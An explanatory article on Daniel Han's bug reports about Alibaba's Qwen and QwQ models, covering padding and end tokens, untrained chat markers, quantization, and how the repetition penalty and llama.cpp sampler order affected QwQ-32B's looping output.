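# Daniel Han on bugs and settings in Alibaba's Qwen and QwQ models

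## Who is Daniel Han, and what can go wrong between a Qwen release and a user's computer?

Daniel Han is a software engineer who founded Unsloth with his brother Michael in 2023. Unsloth makes open-source software for training and running language models on one's own hardware. Han also looks for bugs in newly released open-weight models, whose trained parameters (or weights) anyone can download and run. He publishes what he finds, usually with corrected files and advice on settings. Since November 2024 he has done this for Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, and for QwQ, a branch of Qwen that reasons at length before it answers.

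Before Unsloth, Han spent just over a year at the chip maker NVIDIA in Sydney, speeding up machine-learning algorithms, according to *Daniel Han*, his speaker profile for the AI Engineer conference. The profile also describes how he debugged Google's Gemma model by comparing each layer's output across several implementations. He accepted a fix only if it matched the original implementation, even where a different formula looked better. That seems the right standard, since weights only work properly with the arithmetic that produced them. On *Unsloth AI*, the company's page on the site of its investor Y Combinator, Han puts his own tally at more than 20 bugs in open models. In January 2025 the brothers described four bugs in Microsoft's Phi-4 in Unsloth's *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (2025). Microsoft ran its own tests and then merged a set of changes titled *Suggested tokenizer changes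 by Unsloth.ai*.

Unsloth has a stake in these bug reports because it distributes its own converted copies of the models it repairs, and a bug in the official files is a reason to download Unsloth's. The Y Combinator page lists over 10 million model downloads a month. When Unsloth announced its Phi-4 repairs, it linked to its own Phi-4 files in the same post and boasted that they ranked above Microsoft's on a public leaderboard. This stake doesn't make the reports false, and most of them concern files that anyone can open and check. But because Unsloth converts the models itself, a fault in one of its copies could have started with Unsloth.

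Alibaba treats Unsloth as a partner. Its model team, Qwen, links to Unsloth's guide from the front page of the Qwen3.8 repository and recommends Unsloth among the tools for further training. In *Qwen3.8*, Unsloth thanks Qwen for "day zero access", presumably given so that conversions could be ready at launch.

### Alibaba's releases

The dates below come from Qwen's release logs, except for the two listed only by month, which come from EncycloReader, a copy of Wikipedia. In the model names, 27B means 27 billion parameters, and 80B-A3B means 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are used for each token.

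| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2024 | Qwen2.5, in seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B |
| November 2024 | Qwen2.5-Coder, for programming |
| March 2025 | QwQ-32B, a reasoning model |
| 29 April 2025 | Qwen3, with a thinking mode that users can switch off |
| 21 July to 6 August 2025 | Qwen3-2507, with separate thinking and non-thinking models |
| 11 September 2025 | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B |
| 16 February 2026 | Qwen3.5 |
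| 16 and 22 April 2026 | Qwen3.6, in two sizes |
| 12 and 14 August 2026 | Qwen3.8, as a 2.4-trillion-parameter model and a 27B one |

In thinking mode, a model writes its reasoning between a pair of "think" tags and then gives its answer. Many of the releases come as both a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruct model, which has had further training on instructions and conversations. The two versions can end their output with different markers.

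Han can only examine what Alibaba publishes. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that the company kept the weights of its top models closed from late 2025. It then opened the weights of a model of that class with Qwen3.8. In November, it released its next flagship only through an API, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). It released a smaller Qwen4 model with open weights in early December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

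### From the question to the prompt

Suppose someone has downloaded a Qwen instruct model and types "What is the capital of France?" A chat template, which is a small program in a language called Jinja, adds other text to the question to produce the exact text that the model reads.

*Key Concepts*, a page in Alibaba's Qwen documentation, gives the format. The wrapped question consists of a marker called im_start, the word "user", a line break, the question, a marker called im_end, and another line break. To get a reply, the template then adds im_start, the word "assistant" and a line break, and stops there so that the most likely continuation is an answer. If the user has written no system message (a standing instruction at the top of the conversation), the Qwen2.5 format supplies one: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant."

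Alibaba ships the template alongside the tokenizer's configuration, but a program has to run it. In Transformers, the Python library from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, a function called apply_chat_template does this. Many home users instead use llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on personal computers. The llama.cpp commands that Qwen published for Qwen3 in 2025 include the flag --jinja, which makes the program run the model's own template rather than a built-in approximation.

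A bad prompt can come from Alibaba's template or from a program that runs a good template badly, and the user sees much the same thing either way. Unsloth's troubleshooting page lists gibberish, repeated text and output that never ends. It gives a wrong chat template as the most common cause when a model works in Unsloth but fails elsewhere. This advice is for models that users have trained themselves, but the mechanism is the same for downloaded models.

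Some behavior that looks like a bug is intended. The template for Qwen3-Thinking-2507 writes the opening think tag into the prompt, so the model's output contains only the closing tag, and Qwen's instructions describe this as normal. A chat program that needs both tags to recognize the reasoning may still print it as part of the answer. Templates have grown more complicated since Qwen2.5, with tool calls and past reasoning to handle, and Han has fixed them in models from QwQ to Qwen3.8.

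### Tokens, weights and scores

Next the tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, the numbered units that a model processes. Most are fragments of ordinary text. For example, Qwen's tokenizer splits " tokenization" into " token" and "ization". Qwen2.5 has 151,643 ordinary tokens and 22 special tokens that mark structure, including the markers im_start and im_end. Another special token, endoftext, separates one document from the next in the base model's training data.

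Each special token has to reach the model as a single number. If a program reads im_end as ordinary text, the tokenizer splits it into several pieces, and the model loses the signal that a message has finished. Some programs also put a "start of sequence" token in front of every prompt. This suits certain model families, but Qwen's special tokens don't include one, and Unsloth's troubleshooting page lists the extra token as another possible cause of bad output. The relevant settings are in the tokenizer files, which Alibaba writes and every converter has to carry over correctly.

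At each step of the answer, the model then uses its weights to compute a score for each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Unsloth changes more at this stage than at any other.

Alibaba publishes weights at 16 bits each, so a 27B model takes up about 54 GB (27 billion × 2 bytes), more than most home computers can hold in memory. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. In the simplest form, a converter picks a shared scale s for each small block of weights and replaces each weight w with a small whole number q such that w ≈ s × q. With four bits, q can take only 16 values. The rounding errors pass through every layer and shift the final scores.

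The shift is usually small, but not always. The AI Engineer profile describes an experiment in which Unsloth reduced every part of a Qwen vision model to four bits. The file was 1.36 GB, and the model described a picture of a train as a coastal scene. Keeping the sensitive parts at higher precision increased the file to about 1.8 GB, and the model recognized the train again. Unsloth promotes its conversions on the basis of this selective method, but the smallest versions still lose a lot of accuracy. In August 2026 Han reported one-bit versions of Qwen3.8-27B that ran in 8 GB of memory and kept roughly 77% of the original's accuracy in Unsloth's own tests. Someone who runs such a file and gets a muddled answer can't easily tell whether Alibaba's template or Unsloth's rounding caused it. Users with the hardware can check by running the 16-bit original with the same prompt.

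The converted model usually arrives as a GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp reads, which packs weights, tokenizer data and chat template into one download. If Alibaba corrects its template after the conversion, the user's copy keeps the old one until the user replaces the file or supplies a new template by hand. A converter can also make its own changes, so the user may not be running exactly what Alibaba published. Unsloth's Qwen3.8 files add support for a "developer" role, which some coding tools send, and Unsloth lists better handling of nested tool calls among their features.

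### Choosing the next token

The scores still have to become a single token. The program converts them to probabilities and draws one at random, after samplers have changed or shortened the list of candidates. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all candidates. A low temperature favours the front-runner. When one token leads another by two points, it is about 7 times as likely at T = 1 and about 17 times as likely at T = 0.7.

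The table gives the common samplers, with Unsloth's recommended values for Qwen3.8-27B in the last two columns.

| Sampler | What it does | Off at | Thinking | Non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Divides every score by T | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Top-k | Keeps the k most probable tokens | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Top-p | Keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
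| Min-p | Keeps tokens whose probability is at least m times that of the top token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Presence penalty | Subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token that has already appeared | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Repetition penalty | For tokens already used, divides a positive score by r and multiplies a negative one by r | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose four candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. A top-k of 2 keeps the first two. A top-p of 0.8 also keeps the first two, because the first alone is only 0.60 and adding the second brings the total to 0.85. A min-p of 0.1 keeps the first three, because each has a probability of at least 0.06, a tenth of the highest.

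The two penalties lower a repeated token's score in different ways. A presence penalty of 1.5 takes 1.5 points off whatever the score is. A repetition penalty of 1.05 takes almost a full point off a score of 20 but less than a tenth of a point off a score of 2, so it lowers the highest-scoring tokens most. Often those are tokens that have to recur, such as a variable name in code. If the program counts the prompt as well as the answer, the repetition penalty also lowers the score of im_end, which has already appeared in the prompt, so a setting meant to prevent loops makes it slightly harder for the model to stop.

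DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", goes after repeated sequences instead of single tokens. The program checks whether a candidate would extend a run of n tokens that has occurred before. Once n reaches an allowed length a, it subtracts

multiplier × base^(n − a)

from the candidate's score. With a multiplier of 0.8, a base of 1.75 and an allowed length of 2, a two-token match costs 0.8 points and a six-token match about 7.5. Short phrases can recur almost freely while long loops quickly become expensive.

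Alibaba can recommend values for these settings, and it puts defaults in generation_config.json, but the program or the user can override them. Unsloth's guide to Qwen3-Coder, for instance, gives llama.cpp's default min-p as 0.1 and recommends 0. The advice also varies by model. The Qwen3-Coder guide gives a repetition penalty of 1.05, citing Qwen, while the Qwen3.8 guide turns the penalty off. For the mid-2025 models, Unsloth's *Qwen3-2507* suggests a presence penalty between 0 and 2 to reduce endless repetition. Programs also apply the samplers in different orders, and Han's advice on QwQ-32B's looping depended on that order.

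### Stopping

The program appends the chosen token to the text, runs the model again to get new scores, and repeats this until an end token appears. In a Qwen chat, that token should be im_end. The program identifies it by its number, which it reads from generation_config.json or the GGUF, and hides it from the user.

If the settings name the wrong end token, a model can give a good answer and still produce stray text after it. This happened with Phi-4, which uses the same two markers. In Microsoft's first release, the tokenizer named endoftext as the end token, and the programmer Simon Willison kept seeing a stray im_end after the model's replies. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, Willison credits the Han brothers with the explanation. Microsoft then merged changes that left im_end as the only stop. According to a later proposal on Microsoft's model page, this caused a different failure.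 After "The capital of France is Paris." the model gave endoftext a probability of 0.72 and im_end only 0.27, so a program that always took the most likely token ran past the end and filled the remaining space with unrelated text. The proposal reports the same result in two different programs, which makes a fault in one program an unlikely cause, and recommends accepting both tokens as stops.

A model can also keep generating text without stopping when every file is correct. llama.cpp can generate without limit by discarding the oldest tokens as its context window (the text the model can take in at once) fills up. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, works the same way, and Qwen warned in its instructions in 2025 that Ollama's defaults were a 2,048-token window and no cap on output. Qwen's own commands for the same models allow answers of up to 32,768 tokens. A Qwen3 model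 in thinking mode can fill the 2,048-token window before it finishes reasoning, and Ollama may then discard the question while the model is still working on it. Qwen recommends setting both the window size and the output cap by hand.

Further training can also leave a model unable to stop at the end of an answer. Training software fills out short examples with a padding token, which it leaves out of the calculation the model learns from. If the padding token and the end token share a number, the software leaves out the end token too, so the model doesn't learn to produce it. Han reported this kind of fault in Qwen2.5.

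## What did Han find wrong with the special tokens in Qwen2.5?

Daniel Han reported two problems with Qwen2.5's special tokens in *Qwen 2.5 Coder Fine-tuning*, an article he and Michael Han published on 13 November 2024 to announce Unsloth's support for Alibaba's new coding models. The first is that the padding token should not be endoftext, because people who fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) "will get infinite generations". The second is that im_start and im_end are untrained in the base models, so nobody should use the chat template to train or run a base model. The brothers gave each finding a line or two and referred readers to a post on X for details.

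The padding warning applies to the base models when the training software prepares its data in a common way. It mostly doesn't apply to the instruct models, although the article doesn't exclude them.

### How a shared number hides the end of an answer

Han had explained the mechanism earlier that year in a conference talk, *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* (2024), using Microsoft's Phi-3 as the example. Like Phi-3, a Qwen2.5 base model uses a single token, endoftext (number 151643), as both the end token and the padding token.

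Suppose a batch holds two training answers, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", and each word is one token. The software puts an end token after each answer, then adds three padding tokens to the short one so that both are five tokens long. Training lowers the loss

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the N tokens that count. To leave padding out, the software replaces its labels with the code −100, and many scripts find the padding by looking for its number.

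| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the batch | Paris, end, pad, pad, pad | The, capital, is, Paris, end |
| Tokens that count if end and pad are both 151643 | Paris | The, capital, is, Paris |
| Tokens that count if pad has its own number | Paris, end | The, capital, is, Paris, end |

The long answer loses its end token even though it needed no padding, so training on one example at a time doesn't avoid the problem.

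"Infinite generations" is a little too strong as a prediction. A Qwen base model was originally trained on documents that each ended with endoftext, so it may still stop. But the fine-tuning doesn't teach it where an answer ends, and a short answer doesn't look much like the end of a web page. In *How does one set the pad token correctly (not to eos)*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user reports that a model trained with the same token for padding and end-of-sequence wouldn't stop. That is a single report and the thread isn't about Qwen, but it matches the failure Han described.

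The choice of padding token can affect training, though some developers think it hardly matters. A reply in *Why does the falcon QLoRA tutorial code use eos_token as pad_token?* points out that software normally hides padding with an attention mask, a list of ones and zeros marking which positions the model may look at. But the mask doesn't by itself decide which positions count in the loss, so a script can hide the padding correctly and still delete the end token from the labels.

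Qwen's documentation for Qwen3 relies on the same mask. Alibaba trained its models without padding, and the documentation tells users they can pad with any special token "together with the attention masks". It adds that people commonly use endoftext. That works if the script also uses the mask to find the padding in the labels, because the mask has a one at the real end token and zeros at the padding, even when they share a token ID.

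So the setting is harmful only in software that finds padding by its number rather than its position. Such code is easy to find. In *Fine-Tuning Qwen/Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B*, a Hugging Face forum thread about one of the base models Han was writing about, the suggested code replaces every label equal to the padding number with −100. The fault seems to be shared, since Alibaba's default is risky with ordinary training scripts and those scripts delete labels without checking whether they are actually padding.

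People who only download and run Qwen2.5 don't need to worry about this. A reply in *How to set the Pad Token for meta-llama/Llama-3 Models* notes that the padding token makes no difference when a model runs in a serving program such as vLLM.

### Base models, instruct models and a correction in September

The instruct models use im_end (token 151645) as their end token. In *I periodically encounter infinite generations*, hiauiarau quoted the settings of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, where the tokenizer's end token is im_end, its padding token is endoftext, and generation stops at either one. A script that deletes every endoftext (151643) from the labels leaves im_end in place, so the model still learns to end its turn.

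A user's own code can create the collision in an instruct model. The PyTorch thread quotes a line from a Hugging Face tutorial that sets the padding token equal to the end token. With a Qwen instruct model, that line would replace Alibaba's padding token with im_end and cause the fault Han warned about.

In *Qwen 2.5 Support is here!* (2024), the release notes for its September version, Unsloth reported that all the base models from 0.5B to 72B used im_end as the end token and said it should be endoftext. That was right, since base models end documents with endoftext. But endoftext was already the padding token, which is the default for Qwen's tokenizer in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, so the fix gave the end and padding tokens the same ID.

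| Model | End token | Padding token | Same number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base, before the correction | im_end (151645) | endoftext (151643) | No, but im_end is untrained |
| Qwen2.5 base, after the correction | endoftext (151643) | endoftext (151643) | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 instruct | im_end (151645) | endoftext (151643) | No |
| QwQ-32B | im_end (151645) | endoftext (151643) | No |

The November warning therefore fits the corrected base models best. In his talk, Han suggests padding with a token the model doesn't otherwise use, or adding a new one. The brothers uploaded repaired copies of Qwen2.5 to Unsloth's Hugging Face page, but anyone can make the same change in one line of a training script.

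### Reports of output that never ends

Several people complained of endless output from Qwen2.5 from late 2024 on, but most of their reports don't match Han's diagnosis. For example, hiauiarau ran an instruct model with 8-bit weights and inputs of more than 20,000 characters, and didn't mention fine-tuning. The padding token can't explain the endless output in that case. The length of the input or the rounding of the weights is a more likely cause.

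Ecosyste.ms' *QwenLM/Qwen2.5 issues and pull requests*, a copy of the issue list for Alibaba's repository, lists two more complaints about the 14B instruct model. One user couldn't get it to stop, and another saw repetition after fine-tuning. Padding could be involved in the repetition if the user's script had changed the default, but the default alone wouldn't cause it.

The closest match is Nightoo's case in *Changed EOS token from Qwen2.5?*. Nightoo fine-tuned a base model that the Japanese company rinna had built on Qwen2.5. The fine-tuned model kept writing until it reached the length limit, even though Nightoo had put an end token after every training example. One would expect this if the training software then removed those tokens from the labels. rinna confirmed that its model and the original Qwen2.5 base model both end with endoftext, and asked how Nightoo had handled the tokens.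 Nightoo decided to try the instruct version and closed the thread, so nobody checked the labels.

The same symptom has at least one other possible cause. Forgather's *eos and generate stopping*, part of the documentation for a training tool, points out that someone who trains a base model to end its replies with im_end also has to add im_end to the model's generation settings. Otherwise the program will continue past the end of the reply, even if the model has learned to produce im_end correctly. Printing the labels for one batch and checking whether they include the end token would distinguish this from Han's fault in a minute or so.

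### The untrained chat markers

Han's other finding concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers a model looks up for each token. Training adjusts a token's embedding when the token appears in the text. If im_start never appears in the base model's training data, the model never learns to treat it as the start of a message. The chat template then begins every turn with a token that is meaningless to the model, and the model has to end the turn with an equally unfamiliar one.

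Unsloth's September notes describe a worse result. They warn that the untrained markers cause NaN gradients in fine-tuning. NaN stands for "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation, and a gradient is the correction that training applies to the weights, so a single NaN can ruin a run. The notes don't explain how this happens. One plausible route is through the step in each layer that rescales a vector x to a standard size:

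x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

If x is almost zero and ε is 10⁻⁶, this step multiplies x by up to 1,000 and magnifies the gradients too. In one common 16-bit format, values above 65,504 overflow to infinity, and further arithmetic with infinities can give NaN. This effect would require the untrained embeddings to be very small. A graph in Han's talk shows some unused tokens in Meta's Llama 3 base model at zero, but the November article gives no such figures for Qwen.

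For Qwen the brothers offered a pair of plots, one for the base model and one for the instruct model. They made them with principal component analysis (PCA), which flattens long lists of numbers into a picture. PCA finds the direction u along which the embeddings vary most, and gives each embedding e the coordinate

c = (e − ē) · u

where ē is the average embedding. A second direction, at right angles to u, supplies the other axis. According to the article, the main pattern in the plots reflects how the tokenizer built its vocabulary, by merging short fragments into longer ones. The brothers also point out that im_start and im_end move apart in the instruct model, which they take as a sign that the two tokens are untrained in the base model.

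Flattening embeddings into a plot can only shrink the distances between them. Points that are far apart in the plot therefore have different embeddings, so the instruct plot is good evidence that the markers differ in that model. Points that are close together may still differ in the thousands of dimensions the plot leaves out, so the base plot is weaker evidence. If the brothers ran PCA separately on each model, some of the apparent movement could also come from the different axes. Nor can a plot show how a model behaves. More direct tests would compare the two full embeddings with those of tokens the model certainly never saw, and measure how often the base model produces im_end after a complete answer.

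Still, the finding is probably right, because Alibaba describes its models similarly. Qwen's documentation for Qwen3 says that base models "do not know the predefined chat template". Documentation for the first generation of Qwen, hosted by Mintlify, lists endoftext as the only special token used in the 7B base model and adds im_start and im_end for the chat version.

Han's advice not to use the chat template with the base model is hard to follow in practice, because people fine-tune base models to turn them into chat models. Qwen's page for Qwen2.5-7B advises against using the base model for conversations and suggests further training instead. But the sample code at the top of the same page formats a question with the chat template and sends it to that base model.

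Han's talk gives some workarounds, the simplest of which is to start from the instruct model. Someone who needs the base model can train its embeddings and output layer along with everything else. Training these layers matters with LoRA, a popular method that trains small add-on matrices and usually leaves the embeddings frozen, so an untrained marker stays untrained. Unsloth's software also replaces untrained embeddings with the average of the trained ones, which at least gives them a normal size to start from.

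### The same change for QwQ-32B

Daniel Han and his brother Michael returned to padding on 7 March 2025 in *Run QwQ-32B effectively + Bug Fixes*. Most of the article is about QwQ's loops in ordinary use, which padding doesn't affect. For fine-tuning, they wrote that the end token was correct but the padding token "should probably rather be" vision_pad, and they changed it in Unsloth's copy.

The "probably" is appropriate because QwQ has separate numbers for its end and padding tokens, so they don't collide by default. The change would help someone whose training examples contain endoftext as a real token, for instance between documents. vision_pad looks like a safe choice because it is in the vocabulary for Alibaba's image models, and QwQ reads only text.

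Using vision_pad as the padding token may not always be safe. *Qwen3.5-4B loss exploding* (2026), a reposted answer from the Hugging Face forum, cites a bug report about 4-bit Qwen models that used vision_pad for padding instead of endoftext. Training them on padded batches reportedly produced NaN gradients. The account is second-hand and leaves out who made the files, so the problem can't be attributed to Unsloth. But vision_pad is presumably also untrained in a text-only model, and Han himself had warned about the problems untrained tokens can cause.

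### Alibaba's response

Alibaba seems to have corrected the base models' end token. Ecosyste.ms lists a report by the user Songjw133 that two of the base model's files specified different end tokens, and the issue was closed by November 2024 after nine comments. In its September notes, Unsloth told users to download the tokenizer again "from source", which only makes sense if Alibaba had already replaced the file.

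There is no sign that Alibaba publicly replied to Han about the padding token or changed it. A user called Qubitium had raised the question with Alibaba months before Han's article, in an issue titled "Qwen2: PAD token = EOS token?", which was closed after two comments, according to Ecosyste.ms. ModelCloud, which makes a tokenizer repair tool, also objects to the setting. In *tokenicer 0.0.21*, it calls the padding token of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct "incorrect", and its tool replaces the token automatically.

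The history of Alibaba's files supports the same conclusion. Protect AI's *Qwen / Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*, a security company's list of changes to that model, shows that the last tokenizer upload was in place by 12 November 2024, the day before the article, and that only edits to the description and metadata followed. MLX Community's *Update tokenizer_config.json to match Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct* describes two of the tokenizer edits, which concerned a stray bracket in the chat template and a redundant setting for the start token, not padding. These are instruct files, which didn't have the collision, so leaving their padding unchanged was reasonable. But Alibaba also released QwQ-32B with endoftext as padding four months after the warning, and its Qwen3 documentation still described that choice as normal.

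Han may never have raised the padding problem with Alibaba directly. His Hugging Face activity page, *Daniel Han-Chen*, listed questions he had opened about a model's context length and a rounding constant as of March 2025, but none about padding. The page shows only recent threads, so he could have raised it earlier or in private.

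## Why did QwQ-32B fail to stop, and did Han's settings cure it?

Soon after Alibaba released QwQ-32B in March 2025, people running it at home complained that it repeated itself or never finished an answer. Daniel Han blamed the repetition penalty, which many of them had turned up to prevent these problems, and he was probably right that it did harm. His fix was to change the order of the samplers in llama.cpp, but his list left out the repetition penalty, so llama.cpp stopped applying it. The fix probably worked because of this omission, not for the reason he gave. Alibaba's settings already had the penalty off.

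### Alibaba's advice

On QwQ-32B's Hugging Face page, Alibaba's Qwen team recommends a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95, a min-p of 0 and a top-k between 20 and 40. It warns against greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, because this can lead to endless repetition. The team says users can also try a presence penalty between 0 and 2 where the software allows it, but that a high value may make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse.

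A user pointed out in a discussion attached to Qwen's *QwQ-32B* that Alibaba's settings file sets the repetition penalty to 1.0, which turns it off. Another user there quoted the page's sampling advice without any min-p value, so Alibaba seems to have added the min-p value of 0 later.

The warning about greedy decoding suggests that the model itself is prone to loops. If it has just repeated a 50-token passage, and each token of a further repeat has a 90% chance of being drawn, random sampling will complete the repeat about once in 200 tries, while greedy decoding will complete it every time. Alibaba's settings don't remove the risk, though. If the model gives each repeated token a probability above 95%, a top-p of 0.95 cuts every alternative, leaving no randomness. A Hugging Face thread whose Chinese title means "complex reasoning enters an endless loop" drew 30 comments on the page for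 Alibaba's original weights, not for a conversion.

### Han's diagnosis

In their article of 7 March 2025, Daniel and Michael Han wrote that many people were using a repetition penalty of 1.1 to 1.5, which they said "actually interferes with llama.cpp's sampling mechanisms". According to *教程:如何有效运行阿里千问QwQ-32B* ("Tutorial: how to run Alibaba's QwQ-32B effectively"), a Chinese repost of Daniel Han's announcement, he said that a penalty meant to counteract loops causes them instead.

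The brothers wanted to keep a penalty because they had found it useful against endless output. They said it would work if llama.cpp ran the other samplers first, and they gave a new sampler order. Unsloth's *QwQ-32B*, a longer unsigned guide, credits an X user called krist486 with pointing out the sampler order issue.

| | Sampler order in llama.cpp |
|---|---|
| Han's new order | top_k, top_p, min_p, temperature, dry, typ_p, xtc |
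| The default, as Han cited it | dry, top_k, typ_p, top_p, min_p, xtc, temperature |

The last two samplers in Han's order, typ_p and xtc, are not relevant to the argument, and Han's commands leave them at their default values.

Some users may have had a repetition penalty without choosing one. Ollama applied a penalty of 1.1 by default, according to *llm sampling parameters guide* (2025), while llama.cpp left it off.

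Han had looked at three other explanations first. One was that llama.cpp might be mishandling YaRN, a method for extending the length of text a model can handle. YaRN raises QwQ's limit from 32,768 tokens to 131,072. Han overrode the relevant settings and nothing changed. That isn't surprising if he used the same 16,384-token window as in his published test, since text that short doesn't need YaRN.

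He also suspected the small constant ε in the step that rescales numbers inside each layer. Alibaba's files give 0.00001 for the Qwen2.5-32B base model and 0.000001 for the instruct model, so a mix-up was plausible, but changing the value didn't help. His third suspicion was that llama.cpp and Transformers assign different numbers to tokens, but he compared them with help from a user called kalomaze, and they matched.

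According to the Chinese repost, Alibaba's team also confirmed to Han that long contexts need YaRN. Alibaba's advice on what counts as long is inconsistent. Qwen recommends YaRN above 8,192 tokens for the original model, but above 32,768 in *QwQ-32B-GGUF*, the page for Alibaba's own converted files. The team also cautions that vLLM applies the same scaling to texts of every length, which may hurt performance on short ones, so it recommends turning YaRN on only when needed.

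### What the penalty does to correct code

Suppose the correct next token in a program is a variable name that has already appeared. It scores 5.0, and the best unused alternative scores 4.2. A repetition penalty r divides the first score and leaves the second alone. At temperature T, if these are the only two candidates, the correct token's probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp((4.2 − 5.0/r) / T))

The table gives the result at Alibaba's temperature of 0.6. The last column repeats the calculation for scores of 20 and 16, where the correct token has a much bigger lead.

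| Repetition penalty | Correct token's score after the penalty | Its probability (5.0 against 4.2) | Its probability (20 against 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (off) | 5.00 | 79% | 99.9% |
| 1.1 | 4.55 | 64% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 3.33 | 19% | 1% |

At 1.5, the penalty can overturn a choice the model gave a probability near 100%. Even the drop from 99.9% to 97% matters in a program with hundreds of such choices, because a single wrong name can stop the program from running.

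The penalty is also poorly suited to the loops people were complaining about, because by default llama.cpp checks only the last 64 tokens for repeats. A few lines of Python fit in that window, so the penalty falls on brackets and variable names that have to recur. But if a reasoning model restates a 200-token paragraph, the matching part of the previous copy has already dropped out of the window. The penalty still applies to common words, but it does so whether or not the model is in a loop.

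Penalizing line breaks probably made things worse, because Python uses them to separate statements. llama.cpp used to exempt them from the penalty by default, and its instructions described the exemption as useful for code. *sampling : refactor + optimize penalties sampler* removed the exemption in December 2024.

### The Flappy Bird test

Han's evidence came from a single programming task. He asked QwQ to write a version of the game Flappy Bird in Python, with random colours, random bird shapes, a score display and a way to restart. The published commands used a fixed random seed (3407), a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 40 and a top-p of 0.95. They also set a repetition penalty of 1.1 and a DRY multiplier of 0.5. Han ran the task with and without the new sampler order, on a 4-bit file and on the full 16-bit model.

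With the new order, the 4-bit model wrote a game that ran. Without it, the model looped somewhat and wrote faulty code. One function tried to empty a list called "pipes" that didn't exist, which causes a NameError in Python. The printed code also picks a colour value of up to 300, when the maximum is 255, a bug the brothers don't mention.

At a penalty of 1.5, the model produced badly broken output. It split a variable name into "current_scor e", set the speed of the pipes to an empty pair of brackets, and ended with an excuse about time constraints. One would expect this sort of damage if the penalty pushes down tokens that have to recur.

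The full-precision model also failed without the new order, so Unsloth's rounding of the weights wasn't the main cause. A member of Unsloth also reproduced the repetition with official GGUF files, in a discussion of one of the company's own conversions.

The comparison is a weak test of sampler order, though, because it uses only one prompt and one seed. Fixing the seed doesn't keep the two runs comparable for long, since once they differ by a single token, the model is continuing two different texts. A fair test would run each order with many seeds and count how many of the games work.

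The published settings also differ between versions. In the brothers' article, min-p is 0.01 in the run with the new order and 0.1 in the run without it, so two things changed at once. The command without the new order also lists two repetition penalties, 1.5 and 1.1. Min-p is 0.1 in both runs in the Chinese repost of the early guide and 0.01 in both in the later guide, but all three versions show the same error on the same line. Different settings would be unlikely to produce identical mistakes, so Unsloth probably edited the commands without running the test again. The original comparison may well have held min-p fixed, but a reader can't be sure which value produced the printed code.

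### The sampler missing from Han's list

Han's list has no entry for the repetition penalty, which llama.cpp calls "penalties". The "dry" entry is a separate sampler that penalizes repeated sequences.

Older versions of llama.cpp always applied the repetition penalty, before any of the samplers in the user's list. In December 2024, the developers made it an ordinary named sampler and put it first in the default list. llama.cpp's *Commit Graph* dates the change to 16 December, almost twelve weeks before Han's article. From then on, if the user's list omitted "penalties", the program applied no repetition penalty, whatever value the user had set for it. llama.cpp's *server : add missing docs* had already documented the general rule: "If a sampler is not set, it will not be used."

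So for anyone who followed Han's instructions, which began with downloading the latest llama.cpp, the repetition penalty of 1.1 in the command had no effect in the "fixed" test. It did take effect in the "unfixed" test, which used the default list, because that list includes "penalties". Han was therefore comparing a run without a repetition penalty to a run with one.

The mistake is understandable because the default order Han cited appears in the older documentation, and the developers left an abbreviated version of it in the server's instructions when they changed the code. The actual default was the same list with "penalties" in front. The default still began with "penalties" in the more recent version described in *Sampling args in llama-server*.

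Han could have been using a build from before the change. The penalty would then have run in both tests, but the new list still couldn't have moved it behind the other samplers, so neither version of the program does what the article describes.

Moving the penalty would have helped less than leaving it out. In the example above, temperature divides both scores by 0.6 and the penalty divides one of them by r, so the order of those two steps doesn't matter. The penalty's position relative to top-k, top-p and min-p does matter. If it comes after them, the least likely tokens have already been removed and can't benefit from it, which might have prevented some of the nonsense at 1.5. But a token nearly as likely as the correct one would remain, and the correct token's probability would still fall to 64% or 19%. While preparing the December change, llama.cpp's developers moved the penalties to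 the end of the default list, then returned them to the front.

Han's order does affect repetition in one way. In the default order, llama.cpp applies DRY before dividing the scores by the temperature, so at a temperature of 0.6 a DRY deduction of 0.5 points becomes about 0.83. In Han's order, DRY comes after temperature, so the deduction stays at 0.5. The "fixed" run therefore had weaker protection against repeated sequences and no repetition penalty, but it still produced the better program.

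The brothers' own remark that setting the penalty to 1.0 "also works" supports this. They prefer to keep the penalty on, but their list turns it off, and any benefit they saw with the new list may have come from DRY. Two further runs would settle the question, one using the default order with the penalty at 1.0 and the other using Han's order with "penalties" added after min_p. If the penalty is the cause, the first run should produce good code and the second should still produce mistakes.

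Alibaba adopted much the same approach. The llama.cpp command in Qwen's GGUF instructions lists only the top_k, top_p, min_p and temperature samplers, in Han's order and without DRY. The team links to Unsloth's guide and thanks the company, but only suggests that users see whether the approach meets their needs. The list omits the "penalties" sampler, which also handles the presence penalty. If a user copies the command and then adds a presence penalty, as Alibaba suggests on the same page, it will have no effect.

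### Conflicting advice and mixed results

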